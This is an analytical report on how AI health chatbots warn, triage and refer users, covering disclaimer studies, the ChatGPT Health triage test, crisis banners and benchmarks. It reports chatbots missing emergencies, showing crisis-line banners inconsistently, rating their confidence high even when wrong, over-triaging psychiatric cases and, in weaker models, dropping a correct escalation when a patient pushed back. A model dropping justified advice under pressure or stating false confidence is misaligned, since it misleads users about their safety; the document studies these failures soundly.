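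The summaries were also wrong often enough for a visible warning to matter. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had written a marking scheme for each question, and some schemes listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. When a scheme listed such a claim, 22.2% of the overviews included it. The questions were longer than most searches, with a median of 31 words, so the rate for ordinary searches may differ.

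The overviews also omitted sources, the other cue a reader might use, more often when a mistake would do more harm. Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 17.6% of overviews on high-risk questions, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

Sharma, whose team counted disclaimers in chatbots, told The Guardian that a summary at the top of the page reassures people and discourages them from scrolling or pressing "Show more". If so, the notice mostly reached people who were already reading carefully. When the article was published, Google had removed AI Overviews from some but not all medical searches.

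### What a standard disclaimer changes

Moving the notice to the top would help people see it, but there is little evidence that a standard disclaimer changes what they think. In *Always Check Important Information!*, Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025) ran three experiments with AI-generated scientific texts. A basic disclaimer made no difference compared with having none. Longer disclaimers led people to rate the text as more credible, whether they described AI's strengths or its limitations.

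Readers may take an admission of weakness as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026) proposes this hypothesis in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a few comments in a survey of 52 people. One respondent wrote that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence. The hypothesis would explain Henestrosa and Kimmerle's result.

There is little evidence on how disclaimers affect health decisions. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers were not consistently linked to people's willingness to seek a second opinion. Some participants needed a second opinion, since 27% judged the inaccurate advice about chest pain to be accurate, and 36% did the same for the inaccurate advice about a headache with disturbed vision. The conversations with disclaimers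 also differed from the others in tone, accuracy and subject, and the disclaimers varied, so the study could have missed a real effect.

Reis and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment with conversational assistants in which people who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. The spoken format may matter, because speech is harder to skip than small print.

### Warnings that explain the risks

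Zhou and colleagues used their risk cards to test whether a fuller warning would work better than the standard one-line warning. Of their five groups, the baseline group saw only the standard warning. The other four first worked through a set of cards. Each card paired a risk with a bad conversation about health and explained what was wrong with the conversation. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card, then rate the risk's importance and say whether they had known about it.

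Two of the four sets of cards presented general risks of LLMs, and the other two presented risks specific to health. One set in each pair also had cards explaining how the risks arise, for example that a model generates text by probability and often cannot trace its sources. Everyone then read the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2, and rated their trust.

Average trust fell from 3.13 to 2.73, or by 0.45 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a small to medium effect. People became less likely to see LLMs as competent and honest, and less willing to rely on them, follow their advice or share personal information. Health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones. The general cards also used health examples, so organising the warning around health risks seems to have had its own effect. Explaining how the risks arise made no clear difference.

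Participants' comments suggest why the cards did not make them more confident in deciding when to use an LLM. Many wrote that they would be more careful or verify important information, but few said what they would check or how. One person concluded that LLMs' unreliability "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it". Some misread the examples, including one who thought a card about privacy showed that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records.

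Average confidence may have stayed flat because it moved in opposite directions for different people. Zhou and colleagues asked participants two questions about how LLMs work and how to treat their output. In the baseline group, those with the lowest scores trusted LLMs most and were the most confident about when to rely on them. The cards lowered trust most among low scorers, bringing their trust closer to that of high scorers. With the cards, confidence rose only among high scorers and fell among people who prefer not to think analytically.

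Zhou and colleagues count the cards' failure to raise confidence against them, but lower confidence may have been an improvement for people who knew little and felt sure of themselves. These comparisons come from exploratory analyses of at least ten combinations, of which three were significant. Only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

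The effect also depended on the task. Participants rated their comfort with using an LLM and with using ordinary web search for five tasks. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the cards shifted their preference away from LLMs.

| Purpose | Shift away from LLMs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Managing daily life with a condition or impairment | 0.30 | Yes |
| Medical questions | 0.29 | Yes |
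| Therapeutic mental health support | 0.25 | Borderline |
| Healthy lifestyle advice | 0.11 | No |
| Emotional companionship | 0.07 | No |

Companionship was the only purpose for which people preferred LLMs over search, and they did so with or without the cards. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people value a companion for being available and nonjudgmental, so a warning about accuracy has little bearing on why they use it. To warn people who confide in a chatbot, a company will probably need a different message from the one it shows beside medical answers.

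The experiment has two important gaps. Every group saw some warning, so the results cannot show whether "AI can make mistakes" is better than no warning. The researchers also did not measure actual reliance, so the acceptance gap cannot be calculated. Participants saw the cards only once, which leaves open whether the effect would last over weeks of use, and a product could hardly make people go through the cards before every question.

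### Showing people where a model fails

Demonstrating a model's weaknesses can even raise trust in it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) asked 418 UK adults to judge an AI system that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or harmless moles. Each person saw 15 cases, each with an image, a melanoma score, a reliability score for the prediction and a map of the image areas that had influenced it.

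Before starting, participants received one of five introductions. The shortest contained no example predictions. Others added examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The most detailed also showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the system's prediction.

People who had learned of this weakness trusted the individual predictions more than people given the shortest introduction did, with average ratings of about 0.73 and 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also gave higher estimates of the system's accuracy. Learning of the weakness may not be the cause, because this group received more information of every kind. Their trust did not differ significantly from that of people who saw both sorts of example without the demonstration. A detailed introduction may make a system look well tested, whatever the details are.

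Ventura and colleagues also compared people's ratings with how well the system had performed on the cases they saw. The group that learned of the weakness differed significantly from the group with the shortest introduction on only some of the six performance measures, so the evidence for better calibration is weak. Calibration also showed no sign of improving over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they did not find out whether each prediction was right.

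Differences between the two warnings may explain why these results don't match the fall in trust that Zhou and colleagues found. The cards showed people harmful answers to health questions and explained what was wrong with each. The skin-lesion introduction showed a technical flaw in a system that it otherwise presented as a promising medical tool. People may trust a system less when they can picture the harm, but more when a stated limitation seems like a sign of careful documentation.

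### Whom disclaimers protect

Some researchers think disclaimers protect the company. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* says they may be needed to limit AI companies' liability, but argues that inconsistent or arbitrary ones are unlikely to improve users' trust or health. Its researchers often got around the chatbots' restrictions. *MIRA* (2026), a test of medical answers in two languages, classes disclaimers as "liability hedging" and gives an answer a worse score the more of them it contains.

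Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at MIT, takes the opposing view. He told The Guardian that disclaimers "disrupt this automatic trust" and prompt people to engage more critically. He added that the AI is only part of the problem, because users can leave out context or misjudge their own symptoms. That argument holds however accurate models become, because even an excellent model cannot account for a symptom the user never mentioned.

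Both views can be true, since a company's motive for showing a notice does not determine what readers do with it. But the two purposes call for different designs. A notice meant to limit liability mainly has to exist, and some notices exist because the law requires them. A notice meant to make readers more cautious has to reach them before they accept the answer. Google's notice comes at the end of an expanded summary, so it could limit liability but would rarely make readers more cautious. The permanent line under a chat window is easier to find, but most users have probably stopped reading it after a few weeks.

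On present evidence, the sceptics are closer to the truth about standard disclaimers. Henestrosa and Kimmerle found no effect, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the warnings that clearly lowered trust were much longer and more specific. These findings don't justify removing the standard disclaimer. Reis and colleagues consider a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum for any medical answer, and a notice with so little effect is unlikely to make many readers reject good advice. The greater risk is that a company treats it as a sufficient safeguard.

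Zhou and colleagues suggest pairing a short warning about the task with something the user can do immediately. For questions about breathing, a chatbot could show a fixed notice above its answer: "Chatbots can miss a severe asthma attack. If your inhaler is wearing off within four hours, get emergency help now." The system would only have to recognise the topic, so the notice would appear even when the model had wrongly judged the attack to be mild, which is when a confidence figure or a hedge is most likely to fail. Many people with mild asthma would see the notice unnecessarily, but far less often than they would see a line that appears under every answer.

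## Deciding when to send the user to a human

A fixed notice about asthma reaches everyone who asks about breathing, but a tool that escalates has to decide from what each user has typed so far whether she needs a human, and how soon. Referring too few users leaves people in danger at home, while referring too many sends healthy people to hospital and teaches them to ignore the tool.

### What can trigger a referral

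Fixed rules are the oldest way to decide when to refer someone to a human. Nurses on telephone advice lines follow a written guideline for each main complaint. Each guideline lists questions in order of urgency, from those that call for an ambulance to those that allow home care, and the first "yes" determines the advice. One question is whether vomit contains red blood or black material like coffee grounds, not counting a few red streaks that appeared only once.

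In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), an LLM reads a short note of the case, picks one of 314 of these guidelines and answers its questions. Ordinary software then applies the first-yes rule. This system chose the right level of care in 95% of 566 written cases. When the same model, GPT-5.2, chose the level itself, it was right in 47% of cases and too urgent in 44%. That leaves about 9% in which it was not urgent enough, compared with about 3% for the rule-based system.

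The comparison favours the rules, because the company that owns the guidelines also wrote the cases, each to test one guideline question. It is good evidence that an LLM can follow a rulebook, but it did not test whether patients would do better. The system also treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent. That is reasonable when a nurse has written the note, but a consumer tool would have to ask about what the user left out, because otherwise a user who forgot to mention that she could barely speak would count as speaking normally.

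A risk classifier is a program, trained on messages that clinicians have labelled, that estimates the probability that a new message describes an emergency. It can recognize phrasing that no rule-writer foresaw. Because it runs separately from the chatbot, it could still raise an alarm after the chatbot had called an asthma attack mild. But somebody has to decide how high the probability must be before the tool acts.

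An ordinary chatbot can also leave the decision to the LLM, which writes "see a doctor today" as part of its answer. The model can take the whole message into account, but it often gives the advice at the wrong moment. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) revealed patients' details to 11 models in stages and checked what each model advised at every stage. When the right action was to ask for missing information before choosing a level of care, only 33.5% of answers did so, even though the prompt asked the models to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

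One of their examples is ChatGPT-5.5's reply to "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" It told the user to sit down and sip water, then listed about a dozen warning signs that would justify calling 911. It asked the questions that should have come first only after that list, and a dizzy person may not read that far.

A model's stated confidence is a poor trigger for sending the user to a human. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, asked each chatbot to rate its confidence in its advice. The chatbots rated it "high" in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency. Checking whether several sampled answers agree might work better, but it would miss errors that the model repeats.

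The simplest trigger for a referral is a user's request for a human, because the tool does not have to estimate risk. It cannot be the only trigger, because some people in danger will not ask. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that someone with mania or paranoia may want to discuss their plans or fears without seeing them as a health problem. They therefore wrote roughly a quarter of their test messages as reports from another person, such as a relative.

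A health tool also should not withdraw a referral that the symptoms justify just because the user objects. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi et al., 2026), Amazon's test of AI health agents, found that the weakest models sometimes dropped a correct escalation when the patient pushed back.

A tool can combine these triggers and refer the user if any of them fires. This catches more emergencies but also causes more false alarms. If three independent triggers each fire wrongly for 5% of healthy users, together they would send about 14% of those users to a professional.

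### How likely an emergency has to be

As with hedging, the right cut-off depends on the harm each kind of mistake would do. Let p be the chance that a user has an emergency. If the tool refers her, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm, because the referral is wasted only if she has no emergency. If the tool does not refer her, the expected cost is p × C_missed. Referral is the better choice when:

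p × C_missed > (1 − p) × C_false alarm

Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > C_false alarm ÷ (C_false alarm + C_missed)

If missing an emergency is 20 times as harmful as a needless visit, the threshold for sending a user to hospital is a risk of 1/21, or about 4.8%. A user with an 8% risk should therefore go, even though the cause is 92% likely to be benign. If a needless visit counts as one unit of harm, the average harm is 0.08 × 20 = 1.6 units if she stays at home and 0.92 if she goes.

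| Cost of a missed emergency, compared with a needless visit | Refer when the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| 5 times | 16.7% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

No experiment can settle which row is right, because the ratio is partly a value judgement. A needless visit is a greater burden for someone without insurance, or for a parent who would have to wake three children. The ratio also depends on where the tool sends people. If calling a nurse line is a tenth as burdensome as a hospital visit, and the nurse would recognise the emergency, the ratio rises from 20 to 200 and the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A tool with several routes to human care therefore needs a threshold for each.

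The formula also requires good estimates of small risks, since a tool with a 4.8% threshold has to distinguish a 3% risk from an 8% one. The confidence ratings that Bentegeac and colleagues collected were mostly multiples of five, so they would be too coarse for this even if they were accurate.

### Why most referrals are false alarms

Suppose 10,000 people describe symptoms to a tool and 200 of them have an emergency. The tool refers 90% of those with an emergency (its sensitivity) and makes no referral for 90% of those without one (its specificity).

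| | Emergency | No emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not referred | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 referrals, or about 15.5%, are emergencies. The tool correctly classifies 90% of people with an emergency and 90% of people without one. But people without an emergency outnumber those with one by 49 to 1, so the 10% of them who are misclassified make up most of the referrals.

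This can still be a good result. If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, referral is justified above a risk of 4.8%, and the people referred have an average risk of 15.5%. The same tool would do more harm than good if the company ran it on every health question, including those about diets and lab reports. With 20 emergencies among 10,000 users, it would refer 18 people with an emergency and 998 without one, so 1.8% of referrals would be emergencies. For the benefits to equal the harms at the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 96.4%.

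False alarms can also make later alarms less effective. Hua and colleagues cite research finding that clinicians override medication warnings at high rates and grow tired of alerts that rarely matter. Consumers may well react the same way. Someone who asked the tool in the example about 20 harmless symptoms would get two false alarms on average. If a quarter of users ignored referrals as a result, 45 of the 180 correct ones would be ignored, more than twice the number of emergencies the tool misses.

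Hua and colleagues also cite studies that link crowded emergency departments to delayed care and worse outcomes, so needless visits can harm other patients. Both effects should count toward C_false alarm. A company that counts only the user's lost time will set its referral threshold too low.

### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known test of escalation in a consumer product is the Mount Sinai study that included the asthma scenario described earlier, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began testing OpenAI's health mode two days after its launch in January 2026. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results and vital signs. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting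 care, and whether family or friends had played the symptoms down. These factors gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, for a total of 960 responses.

The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of care. Three physicians had used clinical guidelines to set the right level for each case. Half of the descriptions had only one right level, and the table covers those.

| Right level of care | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
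|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the least and most urgent ones. Most of the over-triage was mild, since the tool usually told people who could have stayed at home to schedule an appointment and never sent them to an emergency department. The under-triage was more serious. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

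Those 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it under-triaged the patient in 17% of responses. The drop from 52% shows how much that figure depends on asthma, but 17% is no better as an estimate of the real-world rate, because the mix of conditions is still arbitrary.

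The asthma patient closely resembles the woman in the running example. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a reliever inhaler four times with only partial relief. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health called the raised carbon dioxide level "an early sign you're not ventilating well", but then cited the patient "still speaking in full sentences" as reassuring. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT Health recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how a condition is progressing. A fixed rule about inhalers that wear off within four hours would probably have caught this case, regardless of the model's assessment.

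Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked for a confidence figure in the prompt. In the published peer review, they report average confidence of 79.3% for correct advice and 76.1% for incorrect advice. When they compared responses to the same case, confidence did not predict which ones were right. Referring users to a human whenever confidence was low would therefore have done little to catch the missed asthma attacks.

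### When someone plays the symptoms down

Reassurance from family or friends changed some of the advice in cases where physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels of care. The recommended level shifted in 3.3% of responses (8 of 240) without a reassuring remark and 13.3% (32 of 240) with one, a smaller effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests.

The 40 shifts were split almost evenly, with 21 towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care. Of the 32 that followed a reassuring remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), but the difference could be due to chance. The remarks made borderline advice less stable, but the study provides no good evidence that they caused ChatGPT Health to miss clear emergencies.

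Race and sex had no significant effect either, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference that would matter to patients.

### Crisis banners

ChatGPT Health also had a "Help is available" banner, meant for users at risk of suicide, that linked to 988, the US crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, again describing each with and without medical findings. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses, and it never appeared for 10 of the 14 descriptions.

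The clearest failure involved a 27-year-old man who had thought of a method of suicide. The crisis-line banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his thoughts and history, but in none when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on his risk of suicide. The answers still included advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable, but they would not have given him a crisis line to call that night.

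Mount Sinai's announcement described the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", meaning they appeared more reliably in less dangerous cases. "Inconsistent" fits the supplementary figures better. The alerts appeared in 17% of responses when the person had a method in mind and 20% when they did not, and 23 of the 25 alerts in the second group came from a single scenario.

If a tool shows the banner inconsistently, users who have seen it once may reasonably expect it whenever the danger is real, and take its absence as a sign that they are safe.

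### Did the test format cause the failures?

The exam-style prompt used to test ChatGPT Health told the model to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the result came from that format.

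Their first experiment, posted in March 2026, used their own versions of the cases. On the asthma case, they kept the content the same and changed only the form of the answer.

| Model | Recommended emergency care, forced letter | Recommended emergency care, free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
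| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models always recommended emergency care when answering in their own words, but usually chose a less urgent option when answering with a letter. The team argued at the time that the answer format, not the models' ability, had caused the failures.

They narrowed that claim after a second experiment. They ran the 60 original descriptions, without the variations in race, sex and so on, through six models. On the four descriptions of emergencies, free text made the results worse.

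| Message and form of answer | Under-triage of emergencies |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style, free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's style, letter | 20.8% |

The two LLM judges had scored every failed free-text answer as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these answers told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a blood sugar or ketone reading was high. The four-level scale had no same-day level, so the judges put them in the level below an emergency. Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have.

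The score can overstate or understate how much the wording matters. In the asthma case, the models typically advised going to urgent care or an emergency department within hours. At two in the morning, that would usually mean the emergency department, but the user has to work this out herself, and a frightened person could easily choose the less alarming option.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question whether the asthma patient needed an emergency department at all. A physician who checked two of the free-text answers to these emergencies considered their advice appropriate and safe. If that physician is right, most of the 52% reflects disagreement among doctors rather than software failure. The original label has stronger support, since three physicians assigned it using asthma guidelines. Still, the case is evidently borderline, and in borderline cases the decision threshold favours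 sending the patient to an emergency department.

Each study supports a narrower conclusion than the headlines suggested. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health itself and showed that, even with clear and complete information, it could recognise danger signs and still advise waiting. Their design cannot show how often this happens in ordinary conversations. Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the failure rate can triple depending on the format of the message and answer, but they tested the underlying type of model and not ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. Because the models wrote a new answer for each format, the experiment also cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

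Neither study let the model ask a question and get a reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider this the most important gap in the research and suggest letting models question a patient who gives scripted answers.

### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continuously updates the model. Both points are fair, but typical use could make the results worse. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* compares the study with a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which LLMs gave accurate advice on their own but did much worse when members of the public supplied the information. People left out details or misread the replies.

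OpenAI had also said at launch that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). That disclaimer does not answer criticism of the product's triage, meaning its recommendations on how urgently users should follow up with a clinician. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that OpenAI presented ChatGPT Health as able to make such recommendations.

### Tests of later models

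Later chatbots have done better, though nobody has repeated exactly the same test on them. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues asked three chatbots 150 questions about breathing and lung problems, 50 of which described emergencies (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). They used the companies' ordinary web pages and let the chatbots answer freely. Two respiratory physicians scored the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

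| Chatbot | Acceptable level of care in emergencies | Under-triage in emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 84% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 62% | 22% |

The two columns do not add up to 100%. An answer cannot be too urgent for an emergency, so the remaining answers must have either given no clear recommendation or fallen into the study's separate category for severe under-triage. ChatGPT-5.5 therefore failed to give acceptable advice in 16% of emergencies, not 8%. That is still far better than 52%, but the cases and scoring differ, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to improvement.

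The physicians also ignored advice that depended on symptoms the patient had not mentioned, so "Go to hospital if you get worse" did not count as sending someone to hospital. This rule is strict but sensible, because a person already in danger should not have to wait for another symptom.

Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations. ChatGPT-5.5 gave clinically consistent answers to 94% of the questions and Grok 4.1 to 84.7%. A user who asks only once can't know whether a second answer would have differed.

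In psychiatry, by contrast, chatbots mostly erred by recommending care that was too urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 112 cases that ranged from routine to emergency. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were too urgent. They chose the right level of urgency only 19.6% of the time for people who needed an assessment within a week. They under-triaged 5.5% of emergencies, always by one level, to care within 24 to 48 hours.

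In the few misses, the chatbots often identified that someone was deteriorating badly but recommended less urgent care because the person had no active suicidal intent or was not violent. As in the asthma failures, where the patient was "still speaking in full sentences", the absence of one familiar danger sign outweighed the signs that were present. The test was also easier than real use, since each message contained every relevant fact and ran to about 560 words.

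The same model can both over-triage and under-triage. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which compares LLM advice with that of physicians, reports that even strong models recommended unnecessary care and failed to recommend care that patients needed. They also changed their recommendations when only medically irrelevant wording changed. Lowering the threshold for referral would reduce the misses but cause more false alarms, and it would not fix the sensitivity to irrelevant wording, which requires a better estimate of risk.

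### How benchmarks score escalation

Developers improve what they measure, so the way a benchmark treats each kind of error affects how cautious the next model will be. Benchmarks differ most in how they treat needless referral.

| Benchmark | Missed emergency | Needless referral |
|---|---|---|
| PatientAgentBench | Lowest possible safety score | Lower triage score, because the level of care should fit the symptoms |
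| VERA-MH (suicide risk) | "High potential for harm" | "Suboptimal but low potential for harm" |
| CARE-Bench | A wrong action | A wrong action, including referral before a necessary question |

CARE-Bench scores models by averaging their performance across its four possible actions, and it gives dangerous errors no extra weight. This exposes models that refer users indiscriminately, but it could also reward a model for choosing the likelier of two levels of care even when the relative harms of the two possible errors justify the more urgent one. The highest score was 63.4 out of 100 with a short safety prompt and 50.4 without one.

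PatientAgentBench comes closest to a real conversation. An LLM plays a patient with a medical record, a personality and a problem, and the model under test can ask questions, book appointments and order repeat prescriptions. Two other LLMs mark the conversation from 1 to 5 on six aspects of quality, with 3 as the pass mark. Vatanparvar and colleagues tested each of ten models on 1,200 scenarios.

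| Model | Passed on triage | Passed on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% | 94% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32% | 79% |

Even weak models reliably escalated obvious emergencies. Most triage failures happened because models recommended care without asking enough questions, especially when the request looked administrative. For example, a patient who asks for a repeat prescription may also have worsening symptoms, but many models processed the order without asking about them.

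The marking has some weaknesses. The judges were Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which also ranked first and second overall, although they did not know which model they were marking. On triage, their scores fell within one point of the clinicians' average in 84% of conversations, a loose standard on a five-point scale. Where the scores differed, the judges tended to be stricter than the clinicians, so the pass rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

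HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark, consists of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians, and emergency referral is one of its themes. Vatanparvar and colleagues note that only 14% of the criteria apply to more than one conversation, which makes the benchmark hard to extend to new cases. The conversations are also fixed, so a model cannot ask a question and then act on the reply. Hua and colleagues add that a response could satisfy such criteria and still refer the patient at the wrong time. A high overall HealthBench score is therefore weak evidence that a model escalates well.

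VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) describes its five questions: whether the chatbot notices possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human care, stays supportive and respects the limits of AI. The worst thing a chatbot does on each question determines its rating, so a warm and helpful conversation cannot make up for failing to provide a crisis line.

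Bentley and colleagues, most of whom work for the mental health company Spring Health, tested whether the ratings are reliable by having clinicians and an LLM judge rate 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the LLM judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. However, the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were.

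The lenient treatment of false positives makes sense for suicide risk, where an unnecessary question or phone number does the user little harm. It would make less sense for emergency referrals, because an unnecessary ambulance trip is expensive. VERA-MH does mark chatbots down for repeating safety questions without reason, which gives developers some incentive not to show a crisis message in every conversation.

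The case for an automatic trigger is also strongest for crisis numbers. In PatientAgentBench, the best models had few outright safety failures, and in nearly all of them the model recognised suicidal thoughts but did not give the number for the 988 crisis line. Vatanparvar and colleagues recommend that software supply the number automatically instead of leaving it to the model. They also added clinical screening and safety principles to an agent's instructions, which raised its pass rates to nearly 99% on all six measures without any change to the model. They based those instructions on failures the benchmark had revealed, so the gain may be smaller on cases it does not cover.

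## Getting the user from the tool to a professional

A correct referral helps only if the user then reaches a professional. If the chatbot in the asthma case did recognise the danger, it could write "see a doctor", show a phone number, offer to book an appointment, connect the woman with a clinician in the same app, or send its answer to a clinician for checking. The table lists these routes from the one that leaves her the most to do to the one that leaves her the least.

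| Route | What the user sees | What reaches the professional | Who is responsible for the next step | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to see a doctor | A sentence in the reply | Nothing | The user | She overlooks it, can't afford a visit or finds the practice closed |
| Phone number | A number or a call button | Only what she says on the phone | The user, then the call handler | Wrong country, a long queue, a caller too breathless to talk |
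| Booking link | Clinicians or free appointments | Often just a name and a reason for the visit | The user, then the clinic | The first free appointment is too late |
| Clinician in the same app | A message or video window | The whole conversation, if the company passes it on | The clinician | Price, waiting time, no licence where the user is |
| Clinician who checks the AI | The AI's answer, sometimes after a delay | The conversation and the AI's answer | The company and its clinicians | Slow review, missed errors, too few clinicians |

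Nobody will notice if the woman reads "see a doctor" and does nothing, but if she has an appointment, the clinic can at least see that she missed it.

### Advice to see a doctor

Chatbots already advise seeing a professional in most answers about symptoms, so the question is what people do with that advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios. For each one, they named the conditions they thought might be responsible and decided what to do as if it had happened at home. The options ranged from self-care to calling an ambulance, and three doctors had agreed on the best one for each scenario.

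Three groups talked to an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were significantly worse at naming a relevant condition. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The models' advice explains part of this, since the models chose the wrong level of care more than 40% of the time even when given the full scenario.

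The rest of the loss happened in conversation, where the model didn't get all the relevant information and participants didn't take up all of its good suggestions. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition 94.7% of the time when it had the full scenario, but only 65.7% of the time when a participant described the problem. Participants then named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary details, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Across all the conversations, the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and about a third were relevant. The share was only slightly higher among the conditions people put in their final answers (38.7%), which suggests that they could not tell good suggestions from bad. Users could easily miss a recommendation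 to see a doctor in the same way if it appears halfway down a list of possibilities.

All three models date from 2024, and current chatbots recognise emergencies much more reliably. That should improve the advice, but it would not by itself make users mention the right symptoms. The researchers also ran the study with LLMs playing the patients, and the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real people. PatientAgentBench tests newer models with similar simulated patients, so its high pass rates may not carry over to the public.

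An experiment from before the chatbot era found people much more willing to follow a tool's advice. Kopka, Schmieding and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of Laypersons' Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, asked 494 US adults whether a man with athlete's foot needed health care or could look after himself. Participants then saw a results screen from a mock symptom checker that always recommended the opposite of their answer. In all, 77.7% switched to the app's advice, including 19 of the 34 people who had been completely certain of their first answer. Neither a picture of a doctor nor an icon representing AI on the screen made a difference.

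Most participants followed the advice whether it was more or less urgent than their own view. Self-care was the right answer, so these participants must have had an acceptance gap close to zero. But the experiment used a single mild condition, and participants who chose wrongly lost only a small bonus. Kopka and colleagues themselves considered it reasonable to see a doctor about the foot.

Presentation probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The mock app gave one diagnosis and one instruction, while Bean and colleagues' participants had to extract a recommendation from a conversation. If so, a tool should put an instruction to seek care on its own, before anything else. This design would also make a wrong instruction to stay at home more persuasive.

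### Phone numbers

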